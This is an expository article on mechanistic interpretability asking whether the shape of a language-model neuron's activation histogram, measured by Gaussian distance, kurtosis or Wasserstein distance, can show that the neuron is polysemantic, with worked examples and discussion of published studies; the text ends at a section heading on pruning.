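# Can the shape of a neuron's activation distribution show that it is polysemantic?

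## What is a polysemantic neuron, and what does its activation distribution record?

A polysemantic neuron is a unit in an artificial neural network that responds to several unrelated things, such as dice and poetry. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute their outputs, would prefer neurons that each represent one thing, because they could then understand a network one neuron at a time. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) reported in *Toy Models of Superposition* that some neurons in the models they had studied correspond cleanly to a single property of the input, but that such neurons seem rare in large language models.

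Researchers normally check whether a neuron is polysemantic by looking at which inputs activate it, using either a dataset with labelled concepts or a person who reads through examples. It would take much less work to ignore the inputs, collect the neuron's values over a lot of text, and look at the shape of their histogram. If responding to several unrelated concepts changes that shape in a recognizable way, a simple statistical test could flag the polysemantic neurons in a whole model. Whether it does depends partly on what the histogram includes and omits.

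### A neuron and its values

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each token it holds a long vector of numbers, which a stack of layers updates in turn. Each layer contains a block called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and the neurons are in there. A neuron multiplies the incoming vector x by its learned weights w, sums the products, and adds a learned constant b, the bias:

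z = w · x + b

The number z is the neuron's pre-activation. A fixed nonlinear function σ turns it into the activation, a = σ(z). One common choice, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. GPT-2 and the Pythia models, which much of this research relies on, use GELU, which multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. GELU turns a pre-activation of 3 into 2.996 and a pre-activation of −3 into −0.004, and it never gives an activation below about −0.17. So a histogram of activations compresses all the negative pre-activations into a narrow range at or just below zero, while a histogram of pre-activations preserves their spread. That spread may be worth keeping, because Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) noted in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that negative values before the ReLU are often interpretable.

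The nonlinear function is also the reason to study these coordinates rather than others. Elhage and colleagues point out that in a layer without one, such as a table of word embeddings, you can apply an invertible linear transformation to all the vectors, undo it in the next set of weights, and get a model that behaves identically but has different coordinates. It therefore makes little sense to ask what a single coordinate means in such a layer. When a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, you generally can't do this. The layer then has a "privileged basis", which makes features more likely to line up with single neurons, though they often don't.

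"Feature" here means a property of the input that the network represents, such as "the text is French". A feature that people have named and labelled is usually called a "concept".

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched the Pythia models for neurons that detect compound words, meaning pairs like "prime factors" whose parts mean something else when apart. For each of 21 compounds, they found many neurons that almost perfectly separated the pair from either word without the other. One of the neurons they examined, number 111 in layer 1 of the smallest model (70 million parameters), fires on "factors" after "prime". On a wider body of text, it also fired on "International Coven" (presumably the start of "International Covenant") and on a huge variety of other, unrelated word sequences.

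In a search of 10 billion tokens of training text, 16 of the 20 examples that activated the neuron most strongly were the letters "he" in German words starting with "Schönhe". Someone who saw only those 20 examples would have come up with a simple but wrong explanation of the neuron.

A neuron's firing rate is the share of tokens on which it is active, and a feature's firing rate is the share of tokens on which it is present. Most features have low firing rates, a property called "activation sparsity."

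### Polysemantic, superposed, faceted

Gurnee and colleagues distinguish polysemanticity from superposition by scale, though people often conflate the two. Polysemanticity is a property of a single neuron, so studying that neuron can establish it. Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, and showing this conclusively requires counting more features than neurons.

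Elhage and colleagues define superposition exactly for the case where each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. If these directions are the columns of a matrix W, the representation is in superposition when WᵀW is not invertible, which is always true when there are more features than dimensions. One of their toy networks had to represent five features in two dimensions. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, training arranged the five directions as a pentagon. An axis can be perpendicular to at most one of these directions, so at least four features contribute to each coordinate. The features interfere, because one active feature looks like a faint presence of others, but this does little harm if features are rarely active together.

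Superposition implies polysemantic neurons, because if a layer of n neurons reacts to far more than n features, the average neuron must react to more than one. But polysemantic neurons don't imply superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features along the diagonals instead of the axes. Both neurons respond to both features, but nothing is in superposition, since there are as many dimensions as features. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) lists regularisation (a penalty on large values) and noise during training among the causes of polysemanticity other than a shortage of dimensions. A statistic computed from one neuron's values can at best detect that the neuron is polysemantic, and a paper that reports it as a measurement of superposition hasn't shown that the layer represents more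 features than it has dimensions.

A monosemantic neuron, the opposite of a polysemantic one, fires if and only if one particular feature is present. The best candidates Gurnee and colleagues found were neurons that respond to the context of a whole passage. One responds to French text, and setting it to zero in the 70-million-parameter model raised prediction error on French sequences by 8% on average, with little effect on other text. However, the neuron also fires on French names within text in other languages. The team did not claim to have proven it monosemantic, because they would first have to define what counts as French and then rule out every rare feature that might also activate the neuron.

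A faceted neuron responds to different things that share a meaning, such as knives, forks and spoons, which are all cutlery, whereas a polysemantic neuron responds to unrelated things, such as dice and poetry. Grouping the texts that activate either neuron would produce several clusters, so counting clusters can't distinguish the two types. Telling them apart also requires judging whether the clusters are related in meaning.

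### The trouble with "unrelated"

There is no agreed formal definition of that judgement. Gurnee and colleagues call their criterion subjective and ask what it would mean for two clusters to have shared meaning. Elhage and colleagues could not settle even on a definition of "feature". They considered defining it as any function of the input, or as any property that humans can understand, but wrote with a third definition in mind, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit that this definition is slightly circular.

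Newer definitions are more explicit but still differ. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes polysemantic neurons as responding to concepts that seem unrelated to humans. Its boxed definition instead requires two distinct concepts, a large activation for each, and evidence that intervening on those activations changes the model's behaviour with respect to both. This definition doesn't require the concepts to be unrelated, so a cutlery neuron would qualify if forks and spoons count as distinct. The causal requirement makes the definition more rigorous, but a record of a neuron's values can't show that it is met.

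Others define the term by a procedure. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) takes the example inputs that characterise a neuron, embeds them as vectors in a space of meanings, splits them into two clusters and scores how much the clusters differ in direction. The score is a matter of degree and sets no line between faceted and polysemantic neurons. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) counts a neuron as polysemantic if it is salient for more than one concept, meaning that it is among the 30% most strongly activated neurons for each. On IMDB, a set of film reviews with two classes, more than 60% of GPT-2's salient neurons were salient for both. But a neuron that responds to film reviews in general, or to plain English prose, would also be salient for both classes, so the criterion looks very loose.

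A neuron that responds to a single word can look polysemantic if the word has several senses. Suppose a neuron fires on "bank" in a sentence about lenders and again in a sentence about rivers. It seems to respond to two unrelated meanings, but it may simply be tracking the word "bank", which is one feature. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested how often this happens by comparing pairs of sentences that shared a word, a meaning, both or neither. In all nine models they tried, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, two uses of one word in different senses activated more similar sets of neurons than two synonyms did. Among neurons that a standard score had flagged as polysemantic, about 57% of the input pairs that led to the flag shared a word form. They chose words that had several senses, so that figure can't be applied to ordinary text. It does show that a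 "ground truth" for polysemanticity can change a good deal depending on what counts as one feature.

### Collecting the distribution

By comparison the histogram is easy to make. Run a large body of text through the model. At every token, write down the neuron's value, one number, and throw the token away. What remains is the activation distribution: a long unordered list of numbers for each neuron, which one can plot or summarise. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, did this with 100 million tokens for three models, one of which has 98,304 neurons. That makes nearly ten trillion values for that model alone, but nobody has to store them, since running totals are enough for a mean or a histogram. They recorded several summaries of the pre-activations, along with the fraction of activations above zero. (They call that fraction "activation sparsity",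 so in their tables a higher number means a neuron that is active more often. It is the firing rate.)

Many analyses also standardize each neuron's values. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) subtracts the neuron's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so that every neuron has mean zero and variance one and only the shape is left to compare. This removes the bias b, because adding a constant to every value moves the mean by the same amount. It also removes the typical size of the neuron's values.

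The distribution also leaves out the text, so it can't show which inputs gave which values. It leaves out the other neurons too, and they can matter a lot. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that each respond more to "social security" than to either word with a different partner. Each of the three also responds to many other inputs, some of them more strongly. But the sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. Separate histograms of the three neurons do not show this separation.

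Suppose that, over 100,000 tokens, neuron A takes the value 5 on 1,000 French tokens and 0 on the rest. Neuron B takes the value 5 on 500 tokens about dice and 500 about poetry, and 0 on the rest. A is monosemantic and B is polysemantic, but their histograms are identical because a histogram doesn't record which tokens produced each value. Any statistic computed from the histogram alone must therefore give A and B the same score.

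The shape of an activation distribution can indicate polysemanticity only with an added assumption about how features set a neuron's values. The natural assumption is that different features drive the neuron to different levels. This is plausible, because Goh and colleagues noticed that some neurons go through a distinct change of regime between medium and strong activations. But it is still a claim about networks that needs its own evidence.

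Rare features are another problem, and even labels don't always solve it. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers. When its activations on paper titles and on everything else were plotted as two separate distributions, it looked like an excellent detector, and it scored above 0.95 out of 1 on the labelled test set. In raw counts, however, paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section titles, which were hard to see in the plot because ordinary tokens far outnumbered them.

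### Why do without labels?

The histogram is still worth examining, mainly because models have so many neurons that nobody will read through examples for each one. The smallest Pythia model has about 12,000 neurons, the one with 6.9 billion parameters has about 524,000, and GPT-3, a model from 2020, has around 5 million.

One answer is to have a language model do the reading. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports using GPT-4 to write and score an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, got an explanation that scored at least 0.8, meaning it accounted for most of the neuron's strongest behaviour. The vast majority scored poorly, and the procedure took a lot of computing. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) reports that GPT-4's explanations cost $200 and took 12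 hours per thousand neurons, with five different prompts for each neuron. At that rate the larger Pythia model would cost about $105,000, or perhaps a fifth of that with a single prompt.

The argument from cost is much weaker than it was in 2023, because labeling has become far cheaper. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that it could label 1.5 million features of GPT-2 for $1,300 with an open model or $8,500 with a commercial one, where earlier methods would have cost around $200,000. These features came from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that splits a layer's activations into many separate directions. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) published descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, written by a fine-tuned model of only 8 billion parameters, and reported that they were about as good as a human expert's on automated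 metrics.

An automatic description of a neuron does not establish whether the neuron is polysemantic. An explainer given the top examples for neuron 111 would have reported German words beginning with "Schönhe", and it would have been right about those examples. Labels also cover only concepts that people can name. Barez and colleagues allow that a network may use concepts with no natural human description, and a labelled dataset will not contain those. A histogram needs no labels and takes little extra computation once the text has gone through the model. Even a mediocre statistic might be useful as a first filter for choosing which neurons to examine more closely. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* proposes this role for its own index. However, a filter still has to beat picking neurons at random, and whoever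 checks its results still has to decide what "unrelated" means.

Researchers have tried three kinds of statistic. The distance to a Gaussian measures how much the distribution of a neuron's standardised values differs from a bell curve. Kurtosis, often reported with skewness, measures how much rare, extreme values contribute to the distribution's shape. Tests for peaks check whether the histogram has one peak or several.

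In statistics, a multimodal distribution is one with several peaks. In interpretability research, "multimodal neuron" usually has the meaning Goh and colleagues gave it, which is a neuron that responds to the same concept in pictures and in written words. An example is the Spider-Man neuron in CLIP, a model trained on images together with text. "Modal" here refers to the kind of input, so a multimodal neuron's activation histogram could have one peak or several.

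## What shape should several concepts give a neuron's activations?

The shape of a neuron's histogram depends on how its features combine to set its value. The usual model is a weighted sum, which follows from an assumption about the vectors that enter the neuron. Elhage and colleagues suppose that each feature has its own direction in the space of those vectors. When several features are present, the vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. A neuron takes the dot product of this vector with its weights, so each feature adds one term to the pre-activation:

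z = b + r₁f₁ + r₂f₂ + … + rₙfₙ + ε

Here f₁ is the strength of the first feature on the current token. It is zero when the feature is absent, which is most of the time. The neuron's response to that feature, r₁, is the dot product of the neuron's weights with the feature's direction. The bias is b, and the noise term ε covers everything the listed features leave out.

*A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (2026) defines a neuron in this model as polysemantic if two or more of its feature weights are non-zero. This definition seems too broad. In superposition the feature directions are not quite perpendicular, so even a neuron perfectly aligned with one feature responds faintly to most of the others, and nearly every neuron in such a layer would count as polysemantic. It makes more sense to require two or more large responses and treat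 the faint ones as noise, though there is no agreed threshold for "large".

Suppose a neuron has a bias of zero and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. It has a response of 5 to dice and 10 to poetry. Each concept is either present at strength 1 or absent, and each appears on 1% of tokens, independently of the other. Over 100,000 tokens, the expected counts are:

| Concepts present | Tokens | Average pre-activation |
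|---|---|---|
| Neither | 98,010 | 0 |
| Dice only | 990 | 5 |
| Poetry only | 990 | 10 |
| Both | 10 | 15 |

The histogram is the sum of four bell curves, one for each row. Statisticians call this a mixture, and the separate curves are its components. There is one component for every combination of features, so ten features give 1,024 components, and 100 features give more than any body of text has tokens. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the regime that matters for neural networks as one where an input has far fewer active features than the network has neurons, and the network has far fewer neurons than features. There are also far fewer features than combinations of active features, which are the components of the mixture.

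Most of the patterns hardly ever occur. Elhage and colleagues used this to analyse the error of their toy networks. They grouped the inputs by how many features were present, and found that the groups with no features or one feature dominate as features become rarer. With ten independent features at 1% each, 90.4% of tokens have no feature, 9.1% have exactly one, and only 0.4% have more. But with 1,000 features at the same rate, the average token has ten of them, and only about four tokens in 100,000 have none. The shape the model predicts for a polysemantic neuron therefore depends on the average number of features present at once, which is the number of features times their firing rate, and not just on how rare each feature is. The shape it predicts when this average is small is nearly the opposite of the one it predicts when the average is large.

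### Few features: separate peaks

The activation distribution of the dice-and-poetry neuron has four peaks, at 0, 5, 10 and 15, because its response levels are far apart compared with the noise. A Gaussian has only one peak, so a neuron with a few strong responses at distinct levels should have a distribution far from Gaussian. A researcher might hope to spot polysemantic neurons by measuring how far their distributions are from Gaussian, or by looking for several peaks.

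There is some evidence that different concepts activate a neuron at distinct levels. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) cites a finding that the concepts of a polysemantic neuron occupy specific ranges of its activation, each roughly Gaussian, with little overlap. However, it also cites neurons whose responses to different categories of token overlap partly or even completely. Plotting a separate curve for each concept also requires tokens labeled by concept. Without labels, only the pooled histogram is available, and a concept present on 1% of tokens may be very hard to see there beside one present on 98%.

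Even when the peaks are clear, we can't infer the number of concepts from the number of peaks. Two independent concepts produced four peaks above, but three concepts that never occur together could also produce four peaks, one for each concept and one for tokens with none of them.

The peaks also depend on each concept being either on or off. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, a feature that was present had a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They call this choice arbitrary and say an exponential or power-law distribution would be just as natural. If dice and poetry varied uniformly, the response to dice would spread evenly between 0 and 5 and the response to poetry between 0 and 10. The histogram would have its large peak at zero and a low shelf to the right that steps down near 5. It would have no second peak, although the neuron still responds to two concepts.

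A neuron can also respond to two concepts with opposite signs. When Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks on features that were never active together, the networks tended to place those features in opposite directions. A neuron aligned with those directions gets a high pre-activation from one feature and a low one from the other, so its distribution could have a peak on each side of zero. The lower peak would show clearly only in the pre-activations. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* uses pre-activations to compute each neuron's distance to a Gaussian.

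### Many features: a bell curve

Now suppose that a neuron adds up many features. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent terms tends toward a Gaussian distribution, as long as a few terms don't account for much of its variance. Elhage and colleagues note in a footnote that sparse variables are very non-Gaussian, but that a superposition of them looks more Gaussian as their number grows.

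For example, suppose a neuron without noise gains 1 from each feature present, and each feature appears on 10% of tokens. With one feature, the value is 0 on 90% of tokens and 1 on the rest, which looks nothing like a Gaussian. With 100 independent features, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 3. About 75.9% of tokens have a value from 7 to 13, compared with 75.7% for a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation. The match is worse in the tail, where values of 20 or more occur on about 0.2% of tokens but the Gaussian predicts 0.08%.

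On this account a polysemantic neuron should be *closer* to Gaussian than a monosemantic one. The two predictions can both be right, for different numbers of features. To see how they fit together, take Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 and add independent concepts, each present on 1% of tokens with a response of 5. One measure of the departure from a Gaussian is excess kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian and high when rare, extreme values dominate. It comes out as follows:

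| Number of concepts | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 5.9 |
| 16 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 |

The score rises up to four concepts and then falls. It is almost the same for one concept as for sixteen, and nearly the same for a thousand as for none. These conditions are generous because all the concepts have the same firing rate and response. If they differed, there would be even more ways to get any given score.

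### The argument from independent component analysis

An established statistical method treats a non-Gaussian distribution as a sign of a *single* source. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) introduces it with the example of two people talking at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a different weighted sum of the two voices, and the task is to recover the voices from the recordings without knowing the weights.

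The method adjusts how it combines the recordings until the result is as far from Gaussian as possible. Any combination of the recordings is also a combination of the voices, and a sum of two independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than either variable alone. So when the result is least Gaussian, one voice should have cancelled out, leaving only the other.

Excess kurtosis shows why this works. Suppose both voices have variance 1 and excess kurtosis K. If we combine them with weights u and v, where u² + v² = 1 so that the combination also has variance 1, its excess kurtosis is (u⁴ + v⁴)K. This reaches its maximum, K, when the combination contains only one voice, and falls to K/2 when it contains both equally (u² = v² = 1/2).

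If neurons worked like these combinations, the most non-Gaussian ones would be the monosemantic ones. But the method only works if the sources are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian. The basic version also assumes no noise and as many recordings as sources. Hyvärinen and Oja also assume that all the sources have the same distribution, to keep the central limit argument simple.

A layer in superposition doesn't meet the requirement on the number of recordings, because it has more features than dimensions. With as many recordings as sources, the method can recover every source by inverting the matrix of weights, but this layer's matrix has no such inverse. A direction that responds to one feature will generally respond to some of the others too, so the least Gaussian direction may not isolate any single feature.

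The method also compares directions within one set of data. It looks for directions where any small change would make the result more Gaussian, and each source has two of these, one for the source and one for its negative. Comparing two neurons that respond to different features is a different task. Suppose neuron A carries one source with an excess kurtosis of 1, while neuron B mixes two sources equally, each with an excess kurtosis of 10. B's excess kurtosis is then 5, so the polysemantic neuron is further from Gaussian. Mixing still made B more Gaussian than either of its sources, but a researcher who has only the two histograms doesn't know what those sources look like.

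More basically, a single neuron's histogram is like a recording from one microphone with its moments shuffled. The method can separate voices because it uses what several microphones recorded at the same moment, but histograms of individual neurons don't show which activations occurred together.

Hyvärinen and Oja also describe projection pursuit, an older technique in which statisticians explore data by looking for directions that show some structure. Statisticians have argued that the least Gaussian directions are the most interesting, and in one of Hyvärinen and Oja's illustrations, such a direction shows that the data fall into clusters. If the data come from independent sources, searching for non-Gaussian directions finds those sources. Otherwise the search still finds non-Gaussian directions, but there is no reason to think that each one corresponds to a single source. A strongly non-Gaussian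 neuron might therefore carry one source or separate several clusters of text.

### Most directions look Gaussian anyway

A near-Gaussian histogram is also weaker evidence than it looks. Diaconis and Freedman (1984), in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit*, proved that under suitable conditions most low-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data are approximately Gaussian. In the one-dimensional case, if you measure how far each of many high-dimensional vectors extends along a randomly chosen direction, the measurements will usually form something like a bell curve. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) extends this result about limits to a fixed number of vectors in a fixed number of dimensions.

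A neuron's pre-activation is this kind of measurement, scaled by the length of its weight vector, plus a bias. So an untrained neuron with random weights could have a Gaussian histogram even if the text contains plenty of structure.

*On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions* (Dümbgen and Zerial, 2011) gives the conditions under which this happens. For two vectors drawn independently from data with q coordinates, the squared length of each divided by q must approach 1 as q grows, and their dot product divided by q must approach 0. In other words, the vectors must have nearly equal lengths and be nearly perpendicular. Diaconis and Freedman had shown that these conditions are sufficient, and Dümbgen and Zerial proved that they are also necessary.

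If the vectors are nearly perpendicular but their lengths vary, a typical projection is a mixture of Gaussians with the same centre and different widths. It has one peak, but its tails are heavier than a Gaussian's. One of Dümbgen and Zerial's examples closely resembles the model of rare features. Each coordinate is either off or on at a fixed strength, and the number that are on follows a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of rare independent events. Each Gaussian's width is proportional to the square root of the number of coordinates that are on.

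With an average of 100 active coordinates, about 96% of vectors have between 80 and 120. The Gaussians for these vectors all have widths within about 11% of the width for exactly 100, so the mixture is nearly a single Gaussian. With an average of ten, about 96% of vectors have between 4 and 16, and the widths differ by up to a factor of two. With an average of 0.1, about 90% of vectors have none, and the projection has a spike at exactly zero. The shape therefore depends on the number of features present at once, as it did for the central limit theorem.

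The theorem also allows a neuron to respond very strongly to a rare concept and still have an approximately Gaussian distribution. "Approximately Gaussian" here means that the share of values below any given point is close to the share a Gaussian would have. If a concept appears on 1% of tokens and moves the neuron's activations on those tokens far to the right, the share below any point changes by at most one percentage point. A statistic that gives extra weight to extreme values could still detect the difference.

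Random directions give little support to the claim that Gaussian neurons are polysemantic. A random direction responds faintly to almost every feature, which makes it polysemantic if any two non-zero weights are enough. But it doesn't respond to dice and poetry in the way that made researchers worry about polysemantic neurons. Trained neurons also don't have random weights. If a trained neuron's activations are clearly non-Gaussian, that may be because training has aligned it with something in the data, which could be one concept or several. Dümbgen and Zerial similarly caution that several normal-looking projections of the data are no reason to believe that its whole distribution is Gaussian.

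### The same histogram from one concept or several

The histogram alone cannot show whether a neuron is polysemantic. A neuron that responds only to French can have the same histogram as one that responds equally to dice and to poetry, if dice and poetry never occur together and their combined frequency equals that of French. Adding the same noise to both neurons leaves their histograms the same, and collecting more tokens only makes the estimate of their shared distribution more precise.

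One graded concept can produce the same peaks as two unrelated concepts even when the neuron responds unequally to those two, as is likely. The neuron in the first table responded at 5 to dice and 10 to poetry, and its histogram had four peaks. Now take a neuron that responds only to how rude the text is, with a response of 5 for each degree of rudeness. Suppose that 0.99% of tokens are mildly rude (strength 1), 0.99% are very rude (strength 2), 0.01% are extremely rude (strength 3), and the rest aren't rude at all. Its average values are again 0, 5, 10 and 15, in the same proportions, so its histogram has the same four peaks.

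The same construction works for any polysemantic neuron in the model. Let s be the sum of all its feature terms, r₁f₁ + r₂f₂ + …, and assume that the noise ε is independent of s. If a single graded feature g with the same distribution replaces s, then b + g + ε has the same distribution as b + s + ε, so the new neuron has the same histogram but responds to only one feature. Without noise, one graded feature can produce any histogram, because g can have any distribution. A monosemantic neuron can also be made polysemantic without changing its histogram, by replacing its feature with two unrelated features that never occur together and that each cover half of the same tokens with the same distribution of strengths.

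This proof doesn't show that all these neurons are equally likely. Perhaps trained networks rarely contain a graded feature with four sharp levels, in which case four peaks would be decent evidence for several concepts. But that is a claim about the features networks learn, and the histogram can't supply it. The two predictions need different assumptions of this kind:

| Assumption about | To infer several concepts from several peaks | To infer many concepts from a near-Gaussian shape |
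|---|---|---|
| Response levels | Each concept is on or off, and different concepts have clearly different responses | No few concepts account for most of the variance |
| Firing rates | Each concept is common enough to form a visible peak, but few combinations are common | Many concepts are present at once |
| Independence | Concepts rarely occur together, or the analyst can recognise the peaks that combinations make | Concepts occur independently, or nearly so |
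| Noise | The noise is narrow compared with the gaps between levels | The Gaussian shape doesn't come from the noise |

Independence is particularly doubtful for language, because many properties of a text occur together. As an extreme case, suppose that the 100 features in the earlier example, each present on 10% of tokens, always appear together. The neuron's value is then 0 on 90% of tokens and 100 on the other 10%. The sum still includes 100 features, but the histogram has two spikes instead of a bell curve.

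The assumption about noise is hard to check because faint responses to thousands of features can add up to a Gaussian. A neuron with no strong response to anything can then look just like one that responds about equally to a great many concepts. Telling them apart requires measuring how the neuron responds to particular concepts, which takes labels or some other way to identify the features.

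## What does distance to a Gaussian find in language models?

Sawmya, Kong and colleagues (2024) found in *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity* that most neurons in three language models have roughly bell-shaped pre-activations, but every MLP block also has a few with very irregular ones. They call these "Wasserstein neurons", after the statistic used to find them, and believe these neurons are a manifestation of polysemanticity. This interpretation fits the prediction that several concepts push a neuron's values apart. But if many concepts add up to a bell curve, the same neurons could be among the least polysemantic in the model.

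### Measuring the distance

The team ran WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, through each model and recorded every neuron's output at every token, before any nonlinear function was applied. They then standardised each neuron's values.

They count every row of every weight matrix in an MLP block as a neuron, which is broader than the usual definition. Pythia's block has two matrices, an "up projection" that produces the pre-activations and a "down projection" that combines the activations into the block's output. Llama models add a "gate projection". Its outputs go through SiLU, a smooth function much like GELU, and then multiply the up projection's outputs. Wasserstein neurons are mostly in the gate and up projections.

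The statistic is the 1-Wasserstein distance (WD) between the standardised values and a standard normal distribution:

WD = ∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(u) − Φ⁻¹(u)| du

F⁻¹(u) is the value that a share u of the neuron's standardised values fall below, and Φ⁻¹(u) is the same for the Gaussian. We can estimate the integral by sorting the neuron's values and an equally large set of Gaussian values, pairing them by rank and averaging the gaps. The result is the average distance, in standard deviations, that you would have to move the values to turn one histogram into the other.

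For example, suppose half of a neuron's standardised values are −1 and half are +1. The WD pairs every negative Gaussian value with −1 and every positive one with +1, so the gap for a Gaussian value x is the difference between |x| and 1. The WD is the average gap, which is about 0.54. A single on/off feature that is present on half of all tokens would produce this distribution, so a monosemantic neuron can have a WD of 0.54.

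The dice-and-poetry neuron from the earlier example has a WD of about 0.28, and so does the rudeness neuron, which has the same histogram.

Sawmya and colleagues illustrate the range with two neurons from Llama-2-7B. One, picked at random, has a WD of 0.050, so its values lie on average a twentieth of a standard deviation from the corresponding values of a Gaussian. The other is a Wasserstein neuron with a WD of 0.524, almost as far from a Gaussian as the two equal spikes. Very different shapes can have the same WD, so this neuron's histogram need not have two spikes.

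The team also considered other statistics, such as entropy, and judged WD the most effective at capturing the difference in shape. They confirmed that WD was high for the irregular neurons they had already noticed. This supports WD as a measure of irregular shape, but it doesn't show how many concepts those neurons respond to.

WD finds neurons that weight size would miss. In one layer of Pythia-1.4B, which has 8,192 neurons, only one of the about 245 neurons in the top 3% by WD was also in the top 3% by average weight size. Two unrelated rankings would share about seven.

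### Mapping difficulty

Sawmya and colleagues link a neuron's distance from a Gaussian to polysemanticity through a property they call entanglement. In superposition, some features have similar directions. They reason that a neuron that has to respond to several such features must produce different outputs for similar input vectors. They measure how much a neuron does this with a second statistic, mapping difficulty (MD), which is calculated from the input vectors as well as the outputs.

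To compute it, take pairs of tokens. For each pair, find the distance between the two input vectors, ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖, and the gap between the two outputs, |yᵢ − yⱼ|. Divide every distance by the largest distance in the set, Nₓ, and every gap by the neuron's median gap, Nᵧ. Then average the ratio of the two over all pairs:

MD = mean of (|yᵢ − yⱼ| / Nᵧ) ÷ (‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ / Nₓ)

If two inputs are the largest distance apart and their outputs differ by the median gap, the pair adds a ratio of 1 to this average. If they are a tenth of that distance apart and their outputs differ by three times the median gap, the pair adds 30.

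A neuron can separate similar inputs only so far. Its output is a dot product, so the gap between its outputs for two inputs equals the length of the weight vector, times the distance between the inputs, times the absolute cosine of the angle between the weight vector and the difference of the inputs. Two similar inputs therefore get very different outputs only if their small difference lies along the weight vector.

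In the same Pythia layer, Sawmya and colleagues found that WD and MD were highly correlated, so they proposed WD as a measure of entanglement. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, a later paper from the same group, checked the relationship in all 32 gate projections of Llama 3.1 8B, which have 14,336 neurons each. Depending on the layer, between 115 and 130 of the 143 neurons in the top 1% by WD were also in the top 1% by MD (a Jaccard index of 0.67 to 0.83). The WD ranking agreed much less with rankings by skewness or kurtosis.

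### How much of the correlation is built in?

WD and MD both depend on the shape of the output distribution, so their correlation is weaker evidence than it would be if they measured separate things. Suppose all pairs of inputs are about equally far apart. Then every input distance divided by Nₓ is close to 1, and MD reduces to the mean output gap divided by the median output gap, which can be computed from the output histogram alone.

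The distances don't have to be equal. If they vary but are unrelated to the output gaps, MD is the same ratio multiplied by the average of Nₓ/‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖. All neurons in a layer receive the same inputs, so this average is the same for each of them and doesn't affect their ranking.

For a Gaussian, the mean gap is 1.18 times the median gap. For the dice-and-poetry neuron it is 1.38 times, because the rare large values raise the mean but barely affect the median. Its WD is higher than a Gaussian's for the same reason. The two statistics don't have to move together, however, as a neuron with uniformly spread values shows:

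| Distribution of the neuron's values | WD | Mean gap ÷ median gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0 | 1.18 |
| Uniform | 0.15 | 1.14 |
| Dice and poetry | 0.28 | 1.38 |

So a positive correlation is not mathematically guaranteed, but one will appear if the non-Gaussian neurons in a real layer mostly have rare large values, even if none of them is especially good at separating similar inputs. The design of MD gives some sign of this. Sawmya and colleagues divided by the median gap instead of the mean because the Wasserstein neuron they studied had a mean gap much higher than its median gap. The ratio of those two gaps depends only on the distribution's shape.

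However, distances between inputs do vary in real models, and they seem to matter. Sawmya and colleagues plotted output gaps against input distances for two Pythia neurons. For the randomly chosen neuron, the gaps shrank as the inputs got closer. But the Wasserstein neuron mapped some fairly similar inputs to outputs almost as far apart as its whole range. This is a real difference in how they treat their inputs, though the comparison covers only two neurons.

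A more recent pruning experiment gives an idea of how much input similarity adds. *The Sparsity Whisperer* (Kong, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) modifies Wanda, a method that chooses which weights to set to zero by multiplying each weight's size by the typical size of its input. The paper replaces the input's size with the typical difference between two inputs. With 65% of the weights removed from Llama 2 7B, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell from 18.81 to 14.61 with random pairs of inputs, and a little further, to 14.14, when each input was paired with its nearest neighbour.

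The random pairs carry no information about similarity. Kong and colleagues prove that the expected squared difference between randomly paired inputs is twice their variance, and a version of the method that only subtracts the mean performed almost identically. So most of the improvement came from measuring variation around the mean, and only a small part from comparing similar inputs. Perplexity fell further, to 13.17, when the method chose for each neuron the pairs whose outputs differed most relative to the distance between the inputs. These results concern pruning and don't show how much of the correlation between WD and MD comes from shape. To find out, one could shuffle the input distances among the pairs, recompute MD, and see how much of the correlation remains.

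### What happens when researchers prune these neurons

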